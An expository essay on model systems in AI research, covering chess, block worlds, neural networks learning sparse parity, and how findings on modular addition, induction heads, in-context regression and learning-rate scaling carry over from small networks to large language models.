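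So chess could produce findings about human thinking that transferred, if researchers studied how people play. Ensmenger also blames minimax more than the game. McCarthy proposed severely limiting the computation programs could use in tournaments, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

Block worlds failed for a different reason. Winograd used SHRDLU to study how people and computers can understand language, but its block world contained hardly any of the common sense on which ordinary conversation depends. Better incentives wouldn't have fixed this, because Winograd was already studying the question he cared about rather than trying to win tournaments. According to the Dreyfuses, he lost faith in artificial intelligence and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger's ideas in his computer science course.

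### What carried over

Several methods carried over from these systems to other problems, so the claim that little did is too harsh. Search became a standard tool for planning routes and proving theorems, and developers now use ratings like Elo's to rank chat assistants. David Waltz, another MIT student, wrote a program that interpreted line drawings of blocks by repeatedly ruling out labels that conflicted with neighbouring ones. Computer scientists have since generalised this method and use it to draw up timetables.

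Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, carried over even further. Arthur Samuel used it for draughts in the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro for backgammon around 1990. When Ensmenger wrote his history, the best Go programs were no better than advanced amateurs. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined neural networks, self-play and search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and defeated Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

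AlphaZero's network picked out the promising moves, as Shannon and McCarthy had wanted. But McCarthy was probably wrong that Go programs would have to divide up the board. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do this, although its network may have learned something similar.

Kasparov, in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, predicted that others could repeat AlphaZero's approach wherever "virtual knowledge can be generated". This prediction has held up well for problems that, like games, have exact rules and an easy way to check success. In 2022 researchers adapted AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, and in 2024 a related system proved difficult theorems in a language that a computer can check. The method is much harder to apply to comforting a friend, because no program can practice this millions of times and reliably score the results.

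Chess was therefore a fair model of problems with exact rules, though not of intelligence as a whole. Even on those problems, progress didn't come from chess alone, because much of the work on self-play was done with other games. Researchers who studied only chess might have taken longer to discover the value of self-play.

### Signs that were available earlier

Researchers could have noticed the limits of chess by tracking how well programs played for a given amount of computation. McCarthy (1989) remarked that Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, had needed millions of times as much computation as its opponent. If a program's rating rises mainly because its hardware is faster, its designers may be learning little about intelligence. Researchers could also have tried the same methods on a slightly different system, such as Go, which minimax programs played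 badly.

A good test of block worlds would have been to measure how much work each new subject required. If a programmer has to consider how every pair of words might interact, 200 words give 19,900 pairs and 20,000 words give almost 200 million, so a vocabulary 100 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much work. In an early 1970s review of British research, the mathematician James Lighthill identified this kind of explosive growth as a general cause of the field's disappointments.

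In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote that programs did well on "toy" problems but hardly approached the competence of a small child when they had to understand space, time or people's desires. They admitted that their vision programs worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows or reflections. They took these failures as a reason to give the programs more knowledge, but did not yet have evidence that this knowledge could be written down.

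## Networks that learn parity as a model of deep learning

Minsky and Papert had already used a much simpler problem to probe the limits of neural networks in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They showed that a network with one layer of adjustable weights can't compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even or odd. Networks with more layers can learn parity, though slowly, and mathematicians can work out roughly how slow any such method must be.

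*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used a version of this problem to study why some abilities seemed to appear all at once as developers made large language models larger. A small network learning parity also goes from guessing to near-perfect answers in a short time, and researchers can watch this happen as often as they like.

### A label that depends on a few hidden inputs

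An input in sparse parity consists of n random bits, x₁ to xₙ, each written as +1 or −1 for convenience. The label y is the product of k of these bits, and the network has to learn which k from examples. The product is −1 exactly when an odd number of the k bits are −1, so y is their parity. The smallest interesting case has n = 2 and k = 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
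| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

If x₁ is +1, the label is +1 in one row and −1 in the other, and the same is true if x₁ is −1. Knowing x₁ alone therefore doesn't help predict the label, and neither does knowing x₂ alone, although the two together determine it.

The table also shows why a single-layer network fails. It predicts +1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and −1 when it is negative. The sums in the first and last rows must be positive, and they add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The sums in the two middle rows must be negative, but they also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative too, which is impossible.

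Sparse parity is one of five tasks in Edelman's dissertation. The others are sparse Boolean functions (rules that depend on only a few input bits), modular addition, the operations of finite groups (such as combining the rotations of a square), and sequences in which each symbol's probability depends on the symbols just before it. He used the sequences to study how language models learn a pattern from the text in their prompt.

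### Few examples and a long search

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48/6 = 19,600 possible triples. The parity of a wrong triple matches the label of a random example half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples. About 15 examples could in principle identify the right triple, and 20 almost certainly would. With n = 100 there are 161,700 triples, but identifying the right one takes only about three more examples.

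The hard part is the search, which computer scientists analyse with Michael Kearns's statistical-query model. In this model, a learner can only request the average of some quantity over all examples, such as the label multiplied by x₄x₉x₁₇, and the answer may be wrong by up to τ. Gradient descent is similar because each step uses an average over a limited batch of examples, which differs slightly from the average over all of them.

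Parity is hard for such a learner because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. If the learner guesses a triple with two of the three inputs right, the average is exactly zero, the same as if all three were wrong. The learner can't get warmer. A cleverer query can test many triples at once, but its average then depends only weakly on each of them. At most about 1/τ² parities can shift the answer to one query by more than τ. For T queries to cover all the possibilities, we need

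T/τ² ≥ c nᵏ

where c doesn't depend on n. With τ at 0.1, a query tests at most about 100 triples, so the learner needs about 200 queries when n is 50 and 1,600 when n is 100.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, escapes this bound because it uses each example exactly. Write the bits as 0s and 1s again, and let sᵢ be 1 if input i counts towards the label and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation for the unknown s₁ to sₙ:

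x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + xₙsₙ = y

where only the evenness or oddness of the sum matters. A few more than 50 examples are usually enough to solve for 50 unknowns, in about n³ = 125,000 elementary steps, however large k is. But elimination works by adding equations together, so a few wrong labels soon contaminate everything. With noisy labels, as Barak and colleagues explain, computer scientists believe that no method can avoid a search that grows like a power of n proportional to k, and cryptographers have built codes on that assumption.

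The bound holds for some ways of training a neural network but not others. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that gradient descent with large batches and some noise can't learn parities efficiently if k grows with n. They also proved that a network trained on one example at a time can learn them if its starting weights are chosen so that training imitates another algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Nobody chooses starting weights that way in practice, so researchers had to run experiments to find out what ordinary training does.

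### A flat loss and a sudden drop

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on sparse parity. Six had two layers, with 10, 100 or 1,000 units in the first. Eight were single units with an unusual activation function, and the last multiplied k weighted sums of the inputs together. They trained each network under 891 combinations of n (10, 20 or 30), k (2, 3 or 4), batch size (1 to 1,024 examples), random starting weights and loss. They drew fresh examples at every step, so a network could not succeed by memorising.

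In every combination, at least five of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment. A simple transformer, the design behind current language models, was less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

On these small problems, the number of steps to success grew roughly as

c n^(αk)

where c and α are small constants that depend on the network. This is close to the statistical-query bound, although nothing in the networks' design favoured rules that depend on only a few inputs. The pattern did not continue indefinitely. For larger n, the time rose faster than the formula predicts.

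In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero. Three results suggest that training was not a random search for the answer. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar times, even with different examples. And if each unit were searching independently, a network with a thousand times as many units should finish far sooner, but beyond a certain size extra units hardly shortened training, even in networks with three million of them.

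They then looked for a number that changes while the loss is flat, and measured the largest distance any first-layer weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose throughout the plateau, and clearly faster than in a network trained on random labels, which is good evidence that training was making progress that the loss did not show.

Whether the error plateaus depends on the network. In wide networks whose units raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start. Barak and colleagues reported this exception but did not explain it.

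### The faint signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues traced the progress to a small difference in the first gradient. One can calculate this difference by hand for a single unit that adds five inputs, each with weight 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the label is y = x₁x₂ and training rewards the unit for outputs that agree with y. On each example, gradient descent changes the weight on input i in proportion to yxᵢ if the total is positive, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

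1. For x₁, which counts towards the label, yx₁ = x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, because x₁² is always 1.
2. Of the 32 possible inputs, 16 have a positive total. Among these, x₂ is +1 in 11 cases and −1 in five, since positive totals tend to come from positive inputs. The average push on x₁'s weight is (11 − 5)/32 = 6/32. By symmetry, the push on x₂'s weight is the same.
3. For x₃, which doesn't count, yx₃ = x₁x₂x₃. In the same 16 cases this product is +1 seven times and −1 nine times, so the average push is −2/32.

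The first step therefore raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ and slightly lowers the other three. One unit can't compute the parity, but it now singles out the right inputs, and a second layer can combine several of these units.

In general, multiplying the label by one of the k hidden inputs cancels that input and leaves a product of k − 1 values, while multiplying it by any other input gives a product of k + 1. The sign of the total correlates more strongly with the shorter product. With n = 51 and k = 4, for example, the average push is about 0.00115 in size for a hidden input and 0.00007 for any other. Single examples vary so much that averaging about 380,000 of them is needed to shrink the random error to 0.00115. At 32 examples per step, that is about 12,000 steps, during which the small pushes add up and the noise mostly cancels.

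The same calculation explains how networks can learn despite wrong labels. If 49% of the labels are flipped at random, the signal shrinks to 2% of its original size, and detecting it takes 2,500 times as many examples. Barak and colleagues found that networks could still learn at this level of noise, so the networks can't have been carrying out Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are noisy.

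What remains to explain is why the error falls so abruptly. Barak and colleagues answered this for a simplified network that divides the inputs into k groups, each containing one hidden input. It computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. If all the weights start at 1 and training follows the exact average gradient, the weight w on each hidden input grows according to

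dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), with time measured so that training ends at t = 1. The weight reaches 2 halfway through, 10 after 90% of the time and 100 after 99%. The other weights stay at 1, but there are so many of them that their combined effect at first outweighs that of the hidden input. With 10,000 inputs in each group, the error stays above 49% until w is about 35, which takes 97% of the training time. Nearly all of the improvement in the error therefore comes in the last 3%, even though the weight grows throughout training.

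Their proof for more ordinary two-layer networks required particular starting weights and batches of about nᵏ examples, but in their experiments networks also learned from other starting weights and from one example at a time. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) later proved that a variant of gradient descent matches the bound. The variant uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount at each step.

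### Data, width, training time and luck

Developers usually train a network by going through a limited dataset many times. Barak and colleagues found that networks trained this way often showed "grokking", meaning that they first memorised their training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied training on limited data systematically in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*.

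They restated the statistical-query bound as a trade-off. Suppose a network has r parameters and trains for T steps, with gradients accurate to within τ. It can't learn every parity with a probability above δ unless

rT/τ² > ½δ × (number of possible hidden sets)

Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the left side is roughly parameters × steps × examples. For n = 200 and k = 3 there are 1,313,400 possible sets. A researcher with half as much data could still satisfy the bound by doubling the size of the network, training for twice as long, or accepting half the chance of success and trying again. But the bound is only a minimum, so none of these is guaranteed to work.

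Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks, with n between 50 and 300 and k at 3 or 4. They varied the width (the number of first-layer units) from 10 to 100,000 and the dataset from 100 examples to a million, and ran each setting 50 times. Wider networks succeeded with less data, and widening a network never noticeably hurt its performance. Classical statistical theory predicts the opposite, because a larger network can more easily memorise a small dataset.

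One proposed explanation for why wider networks can learn parity from fewer examples is that some units happen to start with connections to all the inputs that determine the parity. Suppose that four of 200 inputs determine it, and that each unit begins connected to 20 inputs chosen at random. Roughly one unit in 10,000 will be connected to all four. Finding the four among that unit's 20 inputs, instead of among all 200, takes about a thousandth as many examples. A wider network is more likely to contain such a unit.

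A smaller experiment supports this. Researchers trained a network of 100 units, kept the five with the largest final weights, reset those five to their starting weights and trained them alone. The five learned quickly, while most sets of five units with new random weights did not.

This partly revises the view from 2022 that width brings little advantage and that training is nothing like a search. Even an average unit eventually finds the signal when it has unlimited fresh examples, but it may never do so when data are scarce, in which case a wide network benefits from its many different starting points. Within each unit, the signal still builds up gradually, as Barak and colleagues described.

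Edelman and colleagues then tested whether the lessons held for tables of data, such as records of bank customers or measurements from a telescope. Neural networks often do worse than random forests on such tables. Sparse parity resembles the tables where networks do worse in ways that plausibly matter: many columns are irrelevant, each column has its own meaning, and a small change in an input can change the answer abruptly.

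The experiments used 16 standard datasets and included wide networks in which each first-layer unit started with connections to only a few of a dataset's columns. Greater width helped on almost every dataset, and the sparse connections sometimes helped, especially when data were scarce. The table gives the number of times the best network had the lower error and the number of times the best random forest did.

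| Share of the training data used | Network better | Forest better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 14 | 0 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the advice about building a network carried over better than the hope of learning from very little data. On a credit dataset reduced to 1% of its size, the best network was wrong in 34.2% of cases and the best forest in 24.8%. Edelman and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary.

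### How productive parity is

Parity is productive to study in almost every respect. The researcher chooses the hidden inputs, so she can check whether the network's largest weights are on those inputs. With Centaur, the language model of human behaviour, researchers have no known answer to check against.

Trials also take very little computation. A run in the 2023 experiments took about ten seconds on average, and all 200,000 runs took about 600 hours on a single graphics processor. The computation needed rises steeply with k, however, because the search grows like nᵏ. For n = 50, going from k = 3 to k = 6 raises the number of possible sets from 19,600 to almost 16 million, so most experiments use a k of 2, 3 or 4.

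Researchers can compare their results with theory. The statistical-query bound limits how fast such learning can be, and newer theories predict when it will begin. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) calculates how much data a network needs to learn a sparse parity at a given level of training noise. The simplest version of the theory puts the boundary between failure and success in the wrong place and makes it too gradual. Adding one set of quantities brings the theory's predictions close to the behavior of trained networks, including the odd fact that a moderate amount of noise reduces the data needed.

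Networks trained on parity still surprise researchers, even though the researchers know the answer in advance. Edelman and colleagues found that, in some settings, adding data made networks fail and adding still more made them succeed again. They also found that wide networks did best when each unit started with connections to just two inputs, and they say they don't fully understand why.

Researchers have developed shared tools and conventions for studying parity, as they did for the fruit fly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a study of grokking, reuses the transformer that Barak and colleagues designed, with n = 40 and k = 3. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses parity to check a result obtained mainly on modular addition. It introduces a learning rule that changes which solution a network reaches. With about 2,000 training examples, the rule raised a measure of how widely the network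 spreads computation across its units from 0.15 to 0.96, while accuracy stayed at 100%. Two equally accurate networks can therefore work quite differently inside, and a researcher who looked only at their answers would miss the difference.

McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies could also apply to parity. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a training method that shortens grokking, and tests it on parities with (n, k) equal to (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4). This is a sensible first test, since each problem has between about 80,000 and 230,000 possible hidden sets. But if researchers began designing training methods mainly to learn parity quickly, they would be using parity as a benchmark, and the results would teach them less about other networks.

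### Sudden gains in ability

A single parity doesn't obviously reproduce two parts of the puzzle about language models. The first is that the reported jumps mostly appeared when researchers compared finished models of different sizes, whereas the drop in Barak and colleagues' main experiments happened during one training run. The 2023 experiments partly address this difference. For some dataset sizes, Edelman and colleagues saw the success rate go from 0% to 100% as they widened the network and changed nothing else.

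A language model's overall loss usually falls smoothly, even if particular abilities appear suddenly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) shows how both can be true. In one of its experiments, a network learns many parity tasks at once, some of which come up more often than others. The loss on each task drops sharply, but at different times. The weighted average declines much more gradually, over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on a typical task. If language consists of many small skills of this kind, a smooth overall loss is no evidence against sudden gains in each one. An experiment on parity can't show whether language does consist of such skills.

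Plateaus as long as parity's may be unusual, because partial knowledge probably helps with many everyday tasks. Pure parity is an extreme case, since knowing some of the hidden inputs is no use without the rest. If the label were x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ instead, a network could learn x₁ first, then use it to find x₂, and then x₃. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues gave evidence in 2023 that the time a network needs depends on the largest number of new inputs it has to find at once. That number is 1 for the sum above and 3 for a parity of three inputs.

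### Learning to reason in steps

Since 2024, researchers have also used parity to study chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose the label is the product of four out of 50 inputs, and the learner must find which four. There are 230,300 possible sets. If the training examples also show the product of the first two of those four inputs and the product of the last two, the learner can search for one pair at a time. There are only 1,225 possible pairs, so the search shrinks to a few thousand possibilities.

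*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version of this idea for a one-layer transformer. The transformer can learn the parity in a single update if training covers the intermediate products and supplies the correct earlier steps each time. Without this supervision, any gradient method of limited numerical precision needs many updates.

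A transformer can represent parity without writing out intermediate steps, but learning it that way is hard. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer can compute any parity directly, but that the number of examples it needs to learn one without intermediate steps grows exponentially with k if training memory is limited. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to the parity of all the input bits, where it also finds a much better guarantee with intermediate steps than without. It notes that an earlier, more general explanation of why these steps help is still partly a conjecture.

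Developers now often train language models first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) imitates this process with the parity of 50 bits. The training text mixes short solutions with long ones that show the working. If the long ones are rare, a transformer trained only to predict the text fails on new inputs. After the switch to reinforcement learning, its accuracy rises quickly and its answers get longer, probably because the few answers with full working are more often correct and the rewards make them more common.

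In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) used parity to develop a training method, then tried it on mathematics problems. In their task, a model receives 16 bits. For each one, it writes a bit it chooses, followed by the parity of everything so far. A model that guesses gets all 16 steps right about once in 65,536 attempts, so it almost never earns the full reward. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 1,024 worked solutions and then with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given just for writing the right number of bits.

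Their alternative starts by revealing nearly the whole solution, so that a guess at the last step succeeds half the time. As the model improves, the method hides more of the solution. The same model learned the task in fewer than 700 rounds of training. Amani and colleagues report that the method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics problems when they started from models trained only to predict text. It did not help models already tuned to follow instructions, or models whose earlier training had covered most of the problem types.

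## Whether findings from small networks hold in large models

A biologist can expect a worm's cell-death genes to have human counterparts because worms and humans share an ancestor. Small networks and large language models do not, so researchers need a different reason to expect a finding from one to hold in the other. The two networks may have the same parts or the same training rule, or their task may have few workable solutions. Researchers have looked in larger models for five findings first made in small networks, with mixed results.

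Most of the larger models in these tests have fewer than 20 billion parameters, because researchers need to read and alter a model's internal values, and companies rarely let outsiders do this with their biggest models. A model with eight billion parameters is therefore partly a model system itself, standing in for the larger models behind current chat assistants.

### Addition on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as rotating points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and it can combine two angles x and y with the formula

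cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 9 and 5 this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the total. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. On a circle where each step of 1 covers 40/113 of a turn, for example, the neighbour scores −0.61.

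*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same clock method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. But Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some one-layer transformers average the two points instead, so not even all small networks use the clock method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for it in three language models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models had learned from general text, and they added whole numbers from 0 to 99 correctly in 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of cases, respectively. Each model represented a number by its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and its position along a line, a combination Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, so for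 27 + 38 it gives 5.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal values for that number with values calculated from the helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer. For comparison, they tried copying in the model's own values for the right number, and values from a standard statistical summary that, like the helix, uses nine quantities.

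| Task | Model's own values | Statistical summary | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, without remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect for addition. It does worse than the summary on the last three tasks, so GPT-J may also represent numbers in other ways.

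Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, bring the two helices together, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices, though they suspect it uses the trigonometric formula. The resemblance to the small network is therefore least certain for the addition step.

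*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic in language models into two camps, one holding that models follow an algorithm and the other that they combine many rules of thumb. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued for rules of thumb in 2024, after finding neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range. The two descriptions can overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the answer is even follows a rule of thumb, but it could also be responding to the answer's position on a circle with period 2.

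In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the sum, and another works out its last digit from 6 and 9. Finding the last digit is addition modulo ten, but the model seems to do it with something like a memorised table.

The small network's task also occurs in ordinary language, as when someone asks which day comes five days after Saturday. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by adding in base ten and then converting the total to the relevant cycle, rather than in one step on a circle of seven. If Monday is 1, it adds 6 and 5 to get 11, then converts 11 to 4, which is Thursday. The larger model therefore uses a different procedure on the problem most like the small network's, though it still represents numbers on circles.

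*Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests why such different networks would both use circles. Whether networks trained only on addition developed circles depended on how they split numbers into tokens, the pieces of text a model handles one at a time. Suppose each token of the answer holds three digits. For 123,456 + 700,789, the network has to work out that the last token is 245, because 456 + 789 = 1,245. This is addition modulo 1,000, and networks that had to solve it developed circles. If the whole answer fitted into one token, several methods would work, and whether circles appeared depended on the training algorithm and on chance.

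When a small network and a large model perform the same task, findings from the first can be extended to the second only as far as the task restricts the possible solutions. The use of circles carried over to the larger models, but the particular periods and the one-step procedure did not.

### Heads that copy earlier patterns

Attention heads provide the second case. If a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later says "Ada" again, a good guess for the next word is "Quill". In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that two-layer transformers make such predictions with what they called an induction head. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Quill" carries the mark "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a head in the second layer finds the word with that mark and copies it. The method needs two layers because the second head uses the first one's marks.

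Edelman and coauthors studied how induction heads form in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024). They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next one. Each sequence had its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the symbols it had already seen. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, a network that counts single symbols would predict A, because it is the most common. Counting what followed each earlier A gives B twice and C once, so B is the better guess. The networks first learned to count single symbols and later switched abruptly to counting pairs. They learned about pairs sooner on chains where all symbols were equally common, which made counting single symbols useless.

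In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. The heads appeared in all but the one-layer models. They formed early in training, over a short period in which the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, the researchers showed that this ability depended on the heads by switching them off, but in the largest models their only evidence was that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

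Later experiments on larger models filled part of this gap. In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova took Llama-3-8B and a model with 20 billion parameters, and switched off the few per cent of heads that behaved most like induction heads. Accuracy at recognising abstract patterns fell by up to about 32 percentage points, to close to the level of guessing. But Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared 12 language models in 2025 and found that learning from examples in the prompt depended mainly on another kind of head, especially in the larger models. These heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite", and many of them had been induction heads earlier in training.

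Induction heads therefore carried over well, while the claim that they account for most learning from a prompt became less accurate as models grew. There is fairly strong reason to expect induction heads in large models, because small and large networks both contain attention heads and learn to predict text or symbols that often repeat. The evidence that large models learn in the same order as small ones is weaker. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2022 that language models first predict common words and only later consider which words tend to follow which. But these were frequencies in the training text as a whole, whereas Edelman's networks counted symbols within a single prompt.

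Induction heads can also form part of a longer calculation. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a two-layer transformer reads the values of several variables and must add two of them in modular arithmetic. A modified induction head retrieves the two values, and the next part of the network adds them. This connects the first two findings, but the evidence comes from another small network.

### Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

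Users often teach a language model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues studied a simple version of this with linear regression, which means finding the weights that best turn a list of numbers into a single output. They trained a transformer on prompts that each contained examples generated with a different set of weights. On new prompts, the transformer predicted almost as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method.

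Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed later that year that such a transformer carries out gradient descent as it reads the prompt, without changing its own parameters. Suppose that the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and that the estimated weights start at zero. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the prediction for a new input x is

η × the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x) over all the examples

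where xᵢ · x measures how well an example matches the new input. A simplified attention head can calculate this sum, because it adds up information from earlier positions and gives more weight to those that match the current one.

Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the model has to predict the number that goes with 3. With η at 0.1, the first step gives a weight of 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 and a prediction of 3. A second layer can take another step, raising the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Further layers bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 6.

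Even for small transformers, researchers disagree about this account. Deqing Fu and colleagues argued in 2023 that the predictions improve too quickly from layer to layer for gradient descent and look more like those of a faster method. The training data also matter. Allan Raventós and colleagues found, also in 2023, that a transformer trained on only a few sets of weights behaved as if every new prompt used one of those sets. It handled unfamiliar weights well only after training on many different sets.

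Lingfeng Shen and colleagues tested the account on LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, in a paper first published in 2023. The order of the examples does not change the sum in the formula, but it does affect a language model's answers. The researchers compared learning from the prompt with gradient descent on the same examples and found that the two responded differently to changes in order. They also objected that earlier researchers had trained their transformers only on this kind of prompt, whereas language models acquire the ability to learn from a prompt as a by-product of predicting text.

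Sewon Min and colleagues found another mismatch in 2022. Replacing the correct labels in prompts with random ones barely reduced the accuracy of 12 language models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification tasks, whereas random outputs would ruin a regression. The models had evidently identified tasks they could already do, and used the examples mainly to determine what kind of answer was required.

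Robert Vacareanu and colleagues reported in 2024 that large models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could do regression from examples in the prompt, sometimes predicting numerical outputs more accurately than random forests did. The ability found in small transformers therefore carries over to large models, but nobody has shown that the proposed mechanism does. So far, the work on small transformers offers only a how-possibly explanation of language models, as Schelling's model does of segregation.

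### Learning rates and instabilities

Engineers have had the most success using small networks to choose settings for large ones. The most important setting is the learning rate. Training wastes computation if the rate is too low and can fail if it is too high. A company can't afford to try ten learning rates on its largest model, so engineers compare them on small networks.

The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a wider one. Suppose a unit adds up signals of size 1 from n other units, multiplying each by a weight. The usual training methods for language models change each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the changes all push the same way, the unit's total shifts by about nη. With η at 0.001, the shift is 1 when n is 1,000 but 10 when n is 10,000. To keep the shift the same in the wider network, an engineer has to divide η by ten.

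Greg Yang and colleagues worked out a full set of rules for adjusting the settings of each part of a network as the network gets wider. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of their tests, in which transformers of several widths learned from the same text. With conventional settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks became wider, but under the rules it hardly changed. In 2022 Yang's team chose settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search for settings took 7% as much computation as the final training run.

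Researchers can also use small networks to predict failures in large ones. In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues studied two problems that had disrupted the training of very large transformers. One occurs in attention heads, which turn matching scores into shares of attention. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the scores grow to 20, 10 and 0, the first position gets more than 99.99%, and the head can hardly learn from the others. Wortsman's team produced the same failure in small transformers by raising the learning rate, and the remedy that engineers had used on large models worked there too. The team then tracked how the scores grew with model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would fail at a certain learning rate, which it did when they trained it.

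The justification resembles an engineer's reason for trusting a wind tunnel, and Simon and colleagues compare such settings with the Reynolds number. Small and large networks use the same update rule, and theorists can calculate how its effect changes with width. But they derived the rules for adjusting settings with width for networks of unlimited width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at the widths people use. These rules also don't cover other changes, such as adding layers, which needed separate research. An engineer can use a good learning rate to train a model, but not to predict what the model will be able to do.

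### Hidden progress in larger models

When a network learns sparse parity, its weights on the inputs that determine the answer grow while the loss is still flat. Nanda and colleagues found similar progress in their modular-addition network, where the circles formed gradually before accuracy on new sums jumped. If large models also made gradual progress before a sudden gain, developers might be able to anticipate a new ability.

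The choice of score can hide progress in a language model. Suppose a model has to get five digits right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. The share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks much more sudden. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported jumps arise in this way and disappear under a score that gives partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that on some tasks, even with partial credit, performance stays at the level of guessing until a model's overall loss falls below a threshold. Partial credit wouldn't have revealed the progress in the parity experiments either, because the loss was flat.

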